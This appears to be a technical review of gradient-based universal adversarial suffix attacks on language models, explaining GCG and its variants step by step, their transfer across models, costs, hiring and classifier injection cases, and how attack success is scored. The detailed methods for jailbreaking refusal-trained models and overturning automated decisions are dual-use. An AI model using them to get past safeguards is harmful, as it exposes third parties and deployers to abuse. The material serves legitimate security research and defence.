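# Gradient-based universal adversarial attacks on large language models and what they mean for high-risk deployment

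## What an adversarial suffix is and who could use one

An adversarial suffix is a short string of text that someone adds to a large language model's input to change what the model does. An optimisation program finds the string by trying many small changes and keeping those that make the attacker's intended output more likely. The result often looks like gibberish. A suffix is universal when the same string works on many different inputs. The best-known search methods use gradients, which measure how a model's output would shift if its input changed slightly. Anyone with a copy of the model can compute them. Most of these methods build on Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*.

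Adversarial suffixes matter most where a language model helps decide someone's medical treatment, credit, job or physical safety. Such systems are high-risk because their errors can seriously harm people's health, safety, livelihood or rights. The EU AI Act also gives the term "high-risk" a legal definition.

### Tokens, probabilities and slopes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary is the full list of tokens it can use. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so an answer grows one token at a time. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

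An attacker first chooses a target output. The target loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that output, so the loss falls as the output becomes more likely. Suppose a developer has told a model to answer only in English, and the attacker wants the reply to open with "Bonjour". If that token has a probability of 0.001, the loss is about 6.9. A suffix that raises the probability to 0.5 lowers the loss to about 0.7.

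The model first turns each token into numbers. In a toy vocabulary of four tokens (cat, dog, sat, the), the one-hot vector for "dog" is (0, 1, 0, 0), with a one in the token's position and zeros elsewhere. The model uses this vector to look up the token's embedding, a list of numbers learned in training, and does all later calculations on embeddings.

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each input number, and each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that number rises. Suppose the slopes for the four entries above are (0.4, 0.1, −1.2, 0.3). Replacing "dog" with "sat" lowers the second entry by one and raises the third by one, so the estimated change in the loss is −1.2 − 0.1 = −1.3. One gradient calculation gives such an estimate for every token in the vocabulary. Because slopes describe tiny changes and swapping a word is a much larger change, the attacker's program still has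 to run the model on a promising swap to learn the true loss.

### Refusal training and the chat template

A model trained only on internet text will readily produce objectionable material, so developers add refusal training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, distinguish two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on sample conversations that include refusals. In preference optimisation, the developer trains it on comparisons between answers to make the preferred kind more probable. After either method, the model can still write a forbidden answer but is unlikely to do so in response to an ordinary request. A suffix search looks for an input that makes the forbidden answer more probable again.

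Chatbot software wraps each user message in a chat template, a set of fixed tokens that mark where the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) end, where the user's message begins and where the reply should start. The model receives all of this as one stream of tokens, as *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains. Developers intend the markers to set priorities, with system instructions outranking the user's and text from a tool, such as a web page, treated as information rather than instructions. But the model has only learned this ranking from examples, and the paper cites experiments in which moving an instruction from one role to another often left the output unchanged.

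The user can write only between the markers. A suffix usually goes at the end of the user's message, just before the marker that opens the reply.

People often confuse two kinds of attack on this arrangement, as the programmer Willison (2024) has complained. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is text, hidden in material the model reads, that makes the model follow someone other than its user. Willison's test, reproduced in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, is whether an application joins a trusted prompt to untrusted text; if it does not, there is no injection. The US standards agency NIST (2025) draws nearly the same distinction, between direct prompting and indirect prompt injection. Usage has not settled, though, and Ye and colleagues also speak of prompt injection when a user's message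 imitates a system prompt.

Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and can use them to compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Some services return probabilities along with their answers, which a black-box attacker can use as a score to improve, while others return only text. An attacker without the weights of a commercial model can also optimise a suffix on a freely downloadable model such as Llama or Gemma and then try it on the commercial one. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) calls this route a major vulnerability.

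### From altered images to reusable text

The idea comes from image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. They succeeded with every picture they tried, and the changes were hard to see. In one set of examples, the network labelled every altered picture an ostrich.

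A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reduced the search to a single gradient calculation. Its method changes every pixel by the same tiny amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the network's error. In the paper's demonstration, ε matched the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The paper's proposed explanation is that these small changes add up. If a network sums n inputs with weights of average size m, changing each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by ε × m × n. With enough inputs, the shift is large even though no single pixel changes visibly.

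Each of these alterations was computed for a single picture. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) tested whether one alteration could work on nearly all pictures. Their program went through a set of training pictures. Whenever the current alteration failed on one, the program added the smallest extra change that would make the network err, then reduced the total to keep it within a fixed size. On one network, the final alteration changed the label of 93.7% of pictures not used in the search.

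Text is harder to attack, since nobody can nudge a word by one per cent. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, got round this with slope estimates of the kind described above. They looked for a few tokens that minimised the target loss averaged over a whole batch of inputs:

minimise over s: the average, over inputs t, of L(target, model(s + t))

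Here s is the string, t is an input, and L is the loss. In one test on film reviews, placing three words in front of each positive review cut a classifier's accuracy on those reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. The test excluded words that express an opinion, so the string did not simply state that the film was bad.

That classifier was a small network with one task. In a companion test on a different task, many of the effective words exploited quirks of the training data. Chat models with refusal training resisted automatic searches for some years longer. GCG could attack them reliably, which Zou and colleagues report earlier methods could not do even with full access to the weights.

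### Working on many inputs, working on many models

The word "universal" has two meanings in this research. It can mean that a string works on many inputs to one model, or that it works on models other than the one it was developed on. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, call these intra-model and inter-model transfer. *GhostPrompt* (2026) makes the same distinction for models that process images as well as text. "Universal" occurs twice in the title of Meade and colleagues' paper, and the second use means "across models"; many of the strings they studied did work on new requests to the same model. Here, "universal" means that a string works across inputs to one model, and "transfer across models" means that it works on other models.

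A universal string can transfer poorly to other models. Wallace and colleagues built one to make a system that answers questions by picking a phrase out of a paragraph answer "new york" to any question beginning with "where". When they placed the string in front of the paragraphs for 478 such questions, the system gave exactly that answer 46.7% of the time. On a version of the system that represented words differently, the same string worked 5.9% of the time. A second string, which they optimised on two copies of the original system at once, worked 30.7% of the time on that version, so how an attacker searches for a string affects how well it transfers.

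Conversely, a suffix can transfer across models without being universal. For example, someone might optimise a suffix for one hotel review until a model files the review under "complaints". Two other models might make the same mistake with that review and suffix, even though the suffix does nothing when added to any other review. Image researchers have measured how well alterations tailored to a single input transfer. Szegedy and colleagues altered handwritten digits one at a time to defeat a simple linear classifier, then showed the altered digits to a small neural network, which misread 35.9% of them. Random noise of about the same strength caused that network no errors.

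Both properties come in degrees. Researchers measure them by attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the string produces the unwanted behaviour, as judged by a stated rule. Ball and colleagues found suffixes that failed on the request they were optimised for but succeeded on others. Suffixes may also fail to transfer outside a model family. In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025), a universal injection suffix found on one defended Llama model succeeded 63.9% of the time on a related model, while suffixes found on Mistral and Qwen models scored zero.

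### Three attackers

The attacker Zou and colleagues had in mind is a user who wants forbidden content. This user writes the whole message, reads the reply at once and can try again as often as the service allows. The user is trying to defeat the developer's policy, and any harm falls mostly on third parties. Such a user could in principle optimise a new suffix for each request, since they know exactly what they will ask.

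An outsider who plants text in a web page, an email or a shared document knows much less. He cannot see what the user will ask, what the system prompt contains or what other text will surround his own, and he may never see the output. A string that works in only one setting is of little use to him, so universality is close to a requirement. He could also gain more. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that in the worst case an attacker could do anything that direct access to the model's tools would allow. Ye and colleagues cite a demonstration in which an email invitation was enough to locate a person, extract data and turn on a boiler.

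The attacker could also be the person being assessed. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV that a language model will score. The applicant is entitled to submit the CV and controls all of its text, but does not control what the employer asks the model.

In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) tested this position on harmless sorting tasks, such as deciding whether a news text is about sport. They attacked Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. Plain injected commands such as "Please output no" changed no correct answers in 10,240 paired tests on emails. A single optimised suffix per dataset overturned 114 of 264 correct decisions (43%) on documents not used in the search for it, while a neutral note overturned none. The search excluded any word that named the subject of the question, so the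 right answer stayed the same.

None of those suffixes contains an instruction to the model, so a filter that looks for hidden commands in a CV would not detect them. They fit Willison's test for prompt injection, because the application joins a trusted question to untrusted text, but they work more like the altered images of 2013. NIST calls that older kind of attack evasion, which means changing an input so that a model misjudges it.

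The 43% may not apply to hiring or lending. Liu and colleagues used no gradients, but they read the model's probabilities after every query, while an applicant normally sees a single decision some weeks later. The applicant would have to find a suffix elsewhere, for instance through their own account with the same commercial model. Liu and colleagues tested something similar by moving suffixes between tasks on Jev. The average success rate was 18%, although one suffix overturned 90–100% of the decisions in five other tasks.

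### What a reusable string saves

A universal attack requires only one search, after which an attacker can reuse the result by pasting a few words into a prompt, whereas a tailored attack requires a new search each time.

In Liu and colleagues' tests, a search tailored to a single email took up to 2,000 queries, about two minutes and about $0.10. The search for a universal suffix tried up to 5,000 candidates and scored each on ten documents, for a total of up to 50,000 queries, or roughly $2.50 at the same price per query. The universal suffix is therefore cheaper from about the 26th document onwards. For a thousand documents, separate searches would cost about $100, compared with $2.50 for the universal suffix. Separate searches were also no more effective overall, overturning only 32% of their targets across the same nine datasets. Results varied by task, however, and on news topics separate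 searches did better, at 30% against 10%.

Gradient searches take more computing, which makes reusing a suffix even more attractive. Meade and colleagues allowed up to 24 hours for each search. Few people would spend a day of computing on one message to a chatbot, but spread over thousands of messages, that day amounts to little computing for each.

A universal string saves attackers more than money. Wallace and colleagues pointed out that it can be shared, and that the people who use it need neither the model's weights nor any knowledge of how the search works. It is also harder to detect. David C advises operators to watch for failed attempts, reasoning that attackers will have to refine their text against the live system. An attacker with a finished string has already refined it elsewhere, and so leaves fewer failed attempts for operators to notice.

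An operator who learns of a fixed string can block it, but replacements are easy to generate. Ball and colleagues produced 100 different suffixes for each of 100 requests by changing only the random seed of the GCG search. Many of them failed, but a blocklist would have to keep up with the ones that worked.

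## How gradient search finds a suffix

A search program needs a number to push down. For GCG and most of its descendants, that number is the target loss, which Zou and colleagues define as

L(s) = −log p(y₁ … y_H | x, s) = −Σ log p(y_i | x, s, y₁ … y_{i−1})

Here s is the suffix, the only part the attacker may change, x is the rest of the prompt (the system prompt, the user's request and the template markers), and y₁ to y_H are the tokens of the text the attacker wants. The probability of that text is the product of each token's probability given everything before it, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per target token. To compute the sum, the program adds the target text after the prompt and runs the model once, in what is called a forward pass, which gives the probability of each target token.

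### Aiming at the opening words

Suppose a user wants the model from the earlier example, which must answer only in English, to write a sentence about the weather in French. Zou and colleagues would target the opening of a compliant answer, such as "Sure, here is the sentence in French:". They argue against targeting the French sentence itself because a request usually has many acceptable answers, and the model may give another one a much higher probability than the one the attacker picked. A specific answer also fits only one request, so targeting it doesn't help an attacker who wants a universal suffix.

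This works because the model chooses each token based on what it has already written. After that opening, it is more likely to continue with French words than to refuse. People who write jailbreaks by hand had already used this trick by telling a chatbot to start its reply with "sure".

Zou and colleagues use targets that both agree to the request and repeat it. The single word "Sure" would be a simpler target, but a suffix can make it more probable by changing the subject. In their example, a suffix tells the model to forget the request and tell a joke. The model would then say "Sure" and tell a joke instead of answering the request.

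The target loss only approximates what the attacker wants, because it measures how likely the model is to write a compliant opening, not what follows. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes models that write the compliant opening and then say they cannot help.

### Estimating a swap without testing it

There are too many possible suffixes to find the best one by trying them all. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible strings. Testing a trillion strings a second would take about 10⁷⁸ seconds, far longer than the age of the universe, which is less than 10¹⁸ seconds.

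A smaller search changes one token at a time and keeps the changes that lower the loss. With 20 positions and 32,000 options for each, there are still 640,000 possible swaps, and the program would need a forward pass for every one to choose a single swap.

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a cheaper way to rate swaps. They attacked classifiers that read text letter by letter, and rated each change by the rule that gave −1.3 for replacing "dog" with "sat" in the earlier example:

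predicted change in loss = slope at the new letter − slope at the current letter

The rule rates every possible letter change in a text using one forward pass and one backward pass (the calculation that produces the gradient). In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" made the classifier switch its label for a news item about Soweto from "World" to "Sci/Tech", with 95% confidence. Ebrahimi and colleagues wanted to raise the loss, because it measured the classifier's error on the correct label. A suffix search tries to lower the target loss, so it looks for the changes predicted to reduce it most.

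When one change was not enough, they used beam search, which keeps several of the best partly altered texts at each stage, while a greedy search keeps only one. The search recomputes the gradient for each text before making the next change, because every swap alters the gradient everywhere else in the text.

Wallace and colleagues used the same estimate to build their universal strings. Their program began with a placeholder such as "the the the" and worked through the positions from left to right. It took slopes with respect to the embedding instead of the one-hot vector, but Xu and colleagues show that the two versions agree. A position's embedding is the sum of all the token embeddings in the vocabulary, each multiplied by its one-hot entry. The slope for token v is therefore the embedding gradient multiplied by v's embedding, e_v, and the rule becomes

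predicted change = ∇L · (e_v − e_current)

The prediction depends on how far the swap moves the embedding and whether that direction lowers the loss. The current token contributes the same amount to every candidate at a position, so a program that only ranks candidates within one position can leave it out.

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used this kind of search for a benign purpose, to find out what language models know without training them further. In one task, the program looked for words to place between a film review and a blank, so that the model would fill the blank with a word matching the reviewer's verdict. The best string for one model was five unconnected words, including "atmosphere" and "dialogue", and it did better than the hand-written "this movie was".

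AutoPrompt works on one position at a time. It shortlists the k tokens that the gradient predicts will work best there, runs the model with each one in place and keeps the best. Shin and colleagues set k to 10 or 100 in their film-review tests. They computed the gradient on one batch of examples and tested the shortlist on another, so that a token would not be chosen merely because it suited the examples used to shortlist it.

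### GCG step by step

GCG differs from AutoPrompt mainly in considering every position at every step. Zou and colleagues found that this seemingly minor change made a large difference for the same number of forward passes. A likely reason is that a position chosen in advance may already hold a good token, so testing replacements only there would bring little improvement.

Their main experiments used 20 positions, a shortlist of 256 tokens per position, a batch of 512 tests and 500 steps. With a vocabulary of 32,000, each step goes as follows:

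1. The program runs the model forward and backward once on the current suffix, which at the start is usually a row of exclamation marks. This gives 640,000 slopes, one for every token at every position.
2. At each position, it shortlists the 256 tokens with the most negative slopes. That makes 20 × 256 = 5,120 candidate swaps.
3. It draws 512 swaps at random, each time picking a position and then a token from that position's shortlist. Each draw produces a copy of the suffix with one token changed.
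4. It runs the model on all 512 copies, computes the true target loss of each and keeps the copy with the lowest loss as the new suffix.

Over 500 steps, the program tests 256,000 suffixes. Testing every possible single-token swap would take more than twice as many forward passes for the first step alone. In the method's name, "coordinate" refers to changing one position at a time, and "greedy" to taking the best immediate improvement without planning ahead. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) still presents GCG in these four steps and calls it a standard benchmark for language-model safety.

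Each step tests at most a tenth of the shortlisted swaps, drawn at random, so a new random seed usually gives a new suffix. In the published algorithm, the best of the 512 copies replaces the current suffix even if its loss is higher. Because the loss can rise from one step to the next, it helps to save the best suffix of the whole run, as Zou and colleagues did for the suffixes they later tried on other models.

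Nearly all the computing goes into the forward passes of the last step. Xu and colleagues timed one improved version of GCG at 5.7 seconds per step on a single data-centre chip, so 500 steps take about 48 minutes.

### A toy case

Suppose a suffix is meant to make the English-only model answer in French, and the shortlist for one position in it has shrunk to two tokens, A and B. The first request is for a sentence about the weather, and the second is for a sentence about trains.

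| | Current token | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope, first request | 0.2 | −1.5 | −1.1 |
| Predicted change in loss, first request | | −1.7 | −1.3 |
| Measured change in loss, first request | | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| Slope, second request | 0.1 | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| Sum of the two slopes | 0.3 | −0.3 | −1.9 |

On the first request alone, the gradient predicts a change in loss of −1.5 − 0.2 = −1.7 for A and −1.1 − 0.2 = −1.3 for B, so a program that relied only on the gradient would put A into the suffix. GCG also runs the model with each token in place. A lowers the loss by only 0.3 and B lowers it by 0.9, so GCG keeps B.

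In the GCG lecture slides *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned LLMs*, Wang, Zou and colleagues describe the gradient as the approximate effect of replacing a position with "a little bit of" each possible token. This explains how the prediction for A can be so far off: the loss may fall steeply as the first bit of A is added, then climb most of the way back before the swap is complete. They therefore warn against trusting the approximation too much and recommend running the model on many replacements. The gradient only has to get some good swaps onto the shortlist, and the forward passes then identify them.

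The slopes for the second request predict that A would raise the loss by 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1 and that B would lower it by 0.9. Adding the slopes of both requests gives −0.3 for A and −1.9 for B, so B now ranks first by gradient as well. A looked good because it suited one request, and including the second corrects the ranking before the program runs any tests.

### One suffix for many requests and several models

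The universal version of GCG searches for one suffix that lowers the total loss over a set of requests. The search by Wallace and colleagues also optimized one string over many inputs, but in GCG each request has its own target opening. The program sums the gradients across requests to make the shortlist, then sums the losses to choose the winner.

Before adding the gradients, Zou and colleagues scale each one to unit norm, so that the squares of its entries sum to one. Otherwise a request with very large slopes could dominate the sum. Suppose the first request's slopes in the toy case were ten times larger, at 2, −15 and −11. The plain sums would be −13.8 for A and −11.8 for B, and A would come first again even though it harms the second request. After scaling, A's two slopes nearly cancel to 0.03, while B's add up to −1.14. Scaling gives each request a similar influence on the shortlist,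 and the final choice from that list still depends on the summed losses.

The program also adds requests gradually. It starts with one and adds the next whenever the suffix works on all the current ones. Zou and colleagues found that this gave better results than starting with all of them. It also takes less computation, because the program must test each candidate on every request added so far. With 25 requests, the number they used, a full step takes 512 × 25 = 12,800 forward passes, compared with 512 at the start.

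An attacker who wants a suffix to transfer across models can add losses from several models in the same way. Zou and colleagues began with two sizes of Vicuna, a freely downloadable chat model, and in another run added two sizes of a similar model called Guanaco. The gradients can be added directly if the models share a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Each gradient then has one slope per vocabulary entry, and the 500th entry stands for the same token in every model. Gradients with respect to embeddings usually can't be added this way, because the models' embeddings may differ in length, and even embeddings of equal length need not represent tokens in the same way.

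### Searching through mixtures of tokens

GCG computes a gradient over the whole vocabulary and then changes one token. Image attacks use gradients more fully, by nudging every pixel at once. Several methods bring this to text by letting each position hold a mixture of tokens during the search. In the toy vocabulary of cat, dog, sat and the, the vector (0, 0.3, 0.7, 0) stands for 30% "dog" and 70% "sat". Its embedding is the corresponding weighted average:

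e(π) = π₁e₁ + π₂e₂ + … + π_Ve_V

Here π is the list of nonnegative weights, which sum to one, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The set of all such lists is the probability simplex. The model can process the averaged embedding even though no text corresponds to it, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust every position in small steps. This is a continuous relaxation of the problem.

The difficulty comes at the end, when the attacker needs real tokens. A mixture of two tokens can have a low loss even if each token alone has a high one. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Goldblum and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which replacing an optimised prompt with the nearest real tokens badly damaged its performance. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) calls this drop in performance the "projection gap". The main relaxation methods differ in how they deal with it.

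**GBDA.** Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, search for a probability distribution over texts and then draw texts from it. Each token j at each position has an adjustable score θ_j. To compute a gradient, their program adds random noise g_j to the scores and turns them into weights with a formula called the Gumbel-softmax:

weight of token j = exp((θ_j + g_j)/T) / Σ_v exp((θ_v + g_v)/T)

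The temperature T sets how evenly the weights are spread across tokens. Without noise, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 67%, 24% and 9% at T = 1. At T = 0.1, the first token's weight is more than 99.99%. The formula is smooth, so the program can compute gradients with respect to the scores.

Guo and colleagues also add penalties for text that reads unnaturally or strays from the original meaning. Once the search ends, they draw real texts from the distribution and test them until one fools the model or the budget runs out. Some draws fail even when the search has gone well, because the search minimises only an approximation. Another weakness, according to Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, is that nothing pushes the underlying distribution to settle on one token, even though each noisy sample looks almost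 like a single token at a low temperature.

**PEZ**, a method from Wen and colleagues, keeps two versions of the prompt, one continuous and one made of real tokens. At each step, it finds the real tokens nearest to the continuous version, computes the gradient at those tokens and uses that gradient to update the continuous version. After the last step, it replaces the continuous version with the nearest real tokens.

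The second copy lets small steps add up. Suppose two tokens sit at 0 and 1 on a line, and each gradient step moves the prompt by 0.1 towards 1. A program that rounds to the nearest token after every step returns to 0 each time. PEZ also keeps the unrounded value, which reaches 0.6 after six steps. The nearest token is then the one at 1, so the prompt changes. Wen and colleagues took the idea from research on neural networks whose weights can hold only a few values, where rounding after each step causes a similar problem.

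In their slides, Wang and colleagues advise against any search in continuous space. Geisler and colleagues, writing after GCG appeared, argue that earlier attempts failed because they did not control the error from mixing tokens. Their program uses projected gradient descent, which takes a gradient step on the mixing weights and then makes two corrections.

The first correction returns the weights to the simplex. If a step leaves weights of 0.9, 0.4 and −0.1, the program subtracts 0.15 from each and sets anything negative to zero, which gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0. These are the permitted weights closest to the originals. Tokens with low weights drop out, which already moves the mixture towards a single token.

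The second correction limits how evenly the remaining weights can spread. It uses the Gini index, 1 − Σπ_j², which is zero for a single token and 0.5 for an even mixture of two. In one example with a Falcon model, the two corrections reduced the possible tokens at each position from about 65,000 to about 10.

After every step, the program takes the token with the largest weight at each position, measures the loss of the resulting string, and saves the string if its loss is the lowest so far. It can also change the suffix's length during the search by gradually raising or lowering how much the model attends to a position.

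Each step of this method needs far less computing than a step of GCG, which tests hundreds of strings. On Vicuna, Geisler and colleagues measured 28.2 steps per second for this method and 0.3 for GCG, averaged over prompts processed in parallel. But the method reduced total computing by at most about tenfold, so it evidently needs many more steps than GCG.

They attribute most of the improvement over GBDA to the choice of relaxation. Adding the limit on spread lowered the average loss from 0.085 to 0.078, but this difference is smaller than the standard error of either figure, so it is uncertain whether the limit helps.

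**Exponentiated gradient descent.** Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models*, avoid the first correction by multiplying where the previous method subtracts:

new weight of token j = (old weight × exp(−η × slope of j)) / total

The learning rate η sets the size of the step, and dividing by the total makes the weights sum to one again. A weight that starts above zero can shrink but never becomes negative. If the current token, A and B from the toy case start with a third each and η is 1, one step on the first request gives them about 10%, 54% and 36%. Like the raw gradient, this step mistakenly favours A, and the mistake shows up only as the weights change and the program computes new slopes. To discourage mixtures that round badly, Biswas and colleagues add penalties that grow during the search. They also measure the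 loss of the rounded string after every step.

Biswas and colleagues prove that the basic method converges for small enough learning rates if the loss is sufficiently smooth. The proof guarantees only that the search reaches a point where the slopes are zero, which may not be the lowest point. It also applies only to mixtures, so the rounded string could still have a high loss. As they acknowledge, the proof does not cover the version they used in their experiments, which adjusts its step sizes with an optimiser called Adam.

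Even a string of real tokens can change when an attacker sends it as text. Suppose the search ends with the tokens "note" and "book" side by side. The tokenizer may read "notebook" as one token, so the model receives a sequence the search never tested. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) handles this by converting the tokens to text and back into tokens, which produces the sequence a model would receive.

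*LARGO* (Li, Wang and Mao, 2025) optimises a block of embeddings without requiring them to match any words. It then inserts the block into a prompt that asks the same model to summarise the message, and uses the summary, rather than the nearest tokens, as the candidate suffix. If the suffix fails, the program converts it back into embeddings and starts another round from there, up to a limit of 15 rounds. For a universal suffix, it averages the loss over batches of ten requests. The suffix reads like ordinary prose because the model writes it.

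### Choosing better swaps

Much of the later work keeps GCG's basic loop and tries to waste fewer of its tests. The original algorithm discards the previous gradient at each step. *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum* (Zhang and Wei, 2024) adds momentum, which carries over part of that gradient to make the search steadier. Suppose one token has a slope of −1.5 at one step and 0.9 at the next, while another stays at −0.8. The first gradient alone favours the erratic token, and the second favours the steady one. If both gradients count equally, the erratic token averages −0.3, so the steady token still ranks ahead at −0.8.

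Xu and colleagues object to how GCG scores its candidates. GCG predicts the change in loss by multiplying the gradient by the difference between two embeddings, so a distant token can score well even when it lies in a poor direction. Suppose embeddings have only two coordinates and the loss falls fastest along the first. One candidate lies 3 units along and 4 to the side, and another 2 along and 0.5 to the side. GCG scores the first candidate 3 and the second 2. But the first is 5 units away, well off the best direction, and the gradient is least reliable over long distances.

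Their program therefore shortlists tokens by direction alone, measured by the cosine of the angle between the swap and the direction of steepest descent. The cosines here are 0.60 and 0.97, so the second candidate now ranks first. The program uses distance only within this shortlist, where higher-scoring tokens are more likely to be selected. It then tests the selected swaps with forward passes, as GCG does.

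Other changes concern which position to swap. Li, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, followed GCG for 1,000 steps and found that the winning swaps usually replaced tokens whose own slope was positive. The HotFlip rule may explain this, because it subtracts the current token's slope, so a positive slope makes the predicted fall in loss larger. GCG omits that slope because it doesn't affect the ranking of swaps within a position, but it differs between positions.

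Their program only replaces tokens whose slopes are positive, and it replaces several at once. The number it changes in each candidate is the square root of the number that qualify, so if 16 qualify, it changes 4. They report that it runs up to 1.5 times as fast as GCG. The gradient does not show how several swaps will interact, so this version depends even more on the forward passes.

The starting suffix also affects the search. Xu and colleagues use a method from an earlier variant, I-GCG. They first find a suffix for an easy request, then start the searches for harder requests from that suffix instead of from exclamation marks. In their tests, the first search ran for 1,000 steps and the later ones for 500 each.

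### Changing the objective

Better swaps cannot help if a low target loss fails to produce the answer the attacker wants. Xu and colleagues address the compliant opening followed by a refusal. They first collect a few of the refusals that the model writes in response to the request with random suffixes attached. Then they minimise

−log p(target opening) + α × log p(refusal | target opening)

The first term is the usual target loss. The second, weighted by α = 0.2, is a penalty that grows as a refusal after the opening becomes more likely. In the translation example, the search now seeks a suffix that makes "Sure, here is the sentence in French:" likely and "However, I can only answer in English" unlikely to follow it.

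Once the model writes the target opening, their program switches to a second objective. This makes whatever the model wrote next less likely, which pushes the search towards other answers. The attacker has no correct answer to aim for, so the program assumes that the continuation was bad. If refusals return for three consecutive steps, it goes back to the first objective. A step in the second stage takes 7.1 seconds, about a quarter longer than the 5.7 seconds they measured for I-GCG.

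*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* moves further away from the fixed opening, with an objective that its subtitle calls "adaptive, distributional, and semantic". REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method, samples outputs, scores each one and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. An attacker can therefore reward any answer that fulfills the request, however it begins.

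The objective can also measure something other than the model's words. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, for example, guides the search by internal activations related to refusal. The search also has uses besides attacks. Wen and colleagues used PEZ to find short descriptions of pictures that would make an image generator produce similar ones. For one night scene, PEZ returned a string containing "milkyway" and "campfire". *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) uses PEZ and variants of GCG to build steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's internal activations to change its behavior.

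## Experiments with full access to the model

A suffix search is most likely to succeed when the experimenter has the model's weights, and so can compute exact gradients and make as many attempts as the computing budget allows. Zou and colleagues tested GCG this way in 2023, and most later studies have reused their prompts.

### The 2023 result

Those prompts come from AdvBench, a benchmark with two parts. The first is a list of 500 harmful strings, and an attack succeeds only if the model outputs the string word for word. The second is a list of harmful behaviours written as instructions (520 in the version that later studies use), and an attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply.

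To test for universality, Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 behaviours and then added it to 100 held-out behaviours. The held-out test matters because a suffix may work only on the prompts used to build it. The targets were Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, which have about 7 billion weights each. GCG's suffix worked on 98% of the held-out behaviours on Vicuna and 84% on Llama-2. AutoPrompt, with the same settings, reached 98% on Vicuna and 35% on Llama-2. PEZ and GBDA, which search through mixtures of tokens, did not exceed 6% on either model.

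Vicuna was too easy a target to separate GCG from AutoPrompt. Its makers trained it on conversations shared by chatbot users, whereas Llama-2 went through several rounds of training against manual attacks, according to Xu and colleagues. The harder exact-string test did separate the two methods, even on Vicuna. With a new search for each string, GCG got Vicuna to produce 88% of the strings and Llama-2 to produce 57%, while AutoPrompt managed 25% on Vicuna and 3% on Llama-2.

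When Zou and colleagues optimised a separate suffix for each behaviour on Llama-2, only 56% worked, a lower success rate than with the single universal suffix. *Sockpuppetting* (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026) reports the same pattern on newer models and suggests that a search on one prompt overfits to it. The universal search also uses far more computation per step, which may explain part of the gap.

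The 84% comes from one suffix and 100 prompts. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 76% to 90%, and the choice of random seed adds more uncertainty. The held-out prompts were also less new than the term suggests. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, counted 24 AdvBench prompts that all ask for bomb-making instructions. A random sample of 25 prompts would contain about one of these, and a random sample of 100 would contain four or five.

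### Deciding what counts as success

Reading thousands of answers is slow, so many GCG studies use a program that searches each answer for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts the attack as successful if it finds none.

This rule counts many useless answers as successes. In *SALSA*, Rajput and Subramanyam (2026) show a model responding to a GCG suffix by repeating the words "of the", which contains no refusal. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is asked for fake news and writes an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla, adding that it is false. The rule can also count compliant answers as refusals. For example, the phrase list that Xu and colleagues use as a first filter includes "As an", which would match "As an example".

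StrongREJECT, the benchmark by Souly and colleagues, asks a language model to judge how useful the answer would be to the attacker. The judge decides whether the model refused and rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer that does not refuse but rates only 2 for specificity and 3 for conviction scores (0.25 + 0.5)/2, or about 0.38, whereas it would get the full score under phrase matching.

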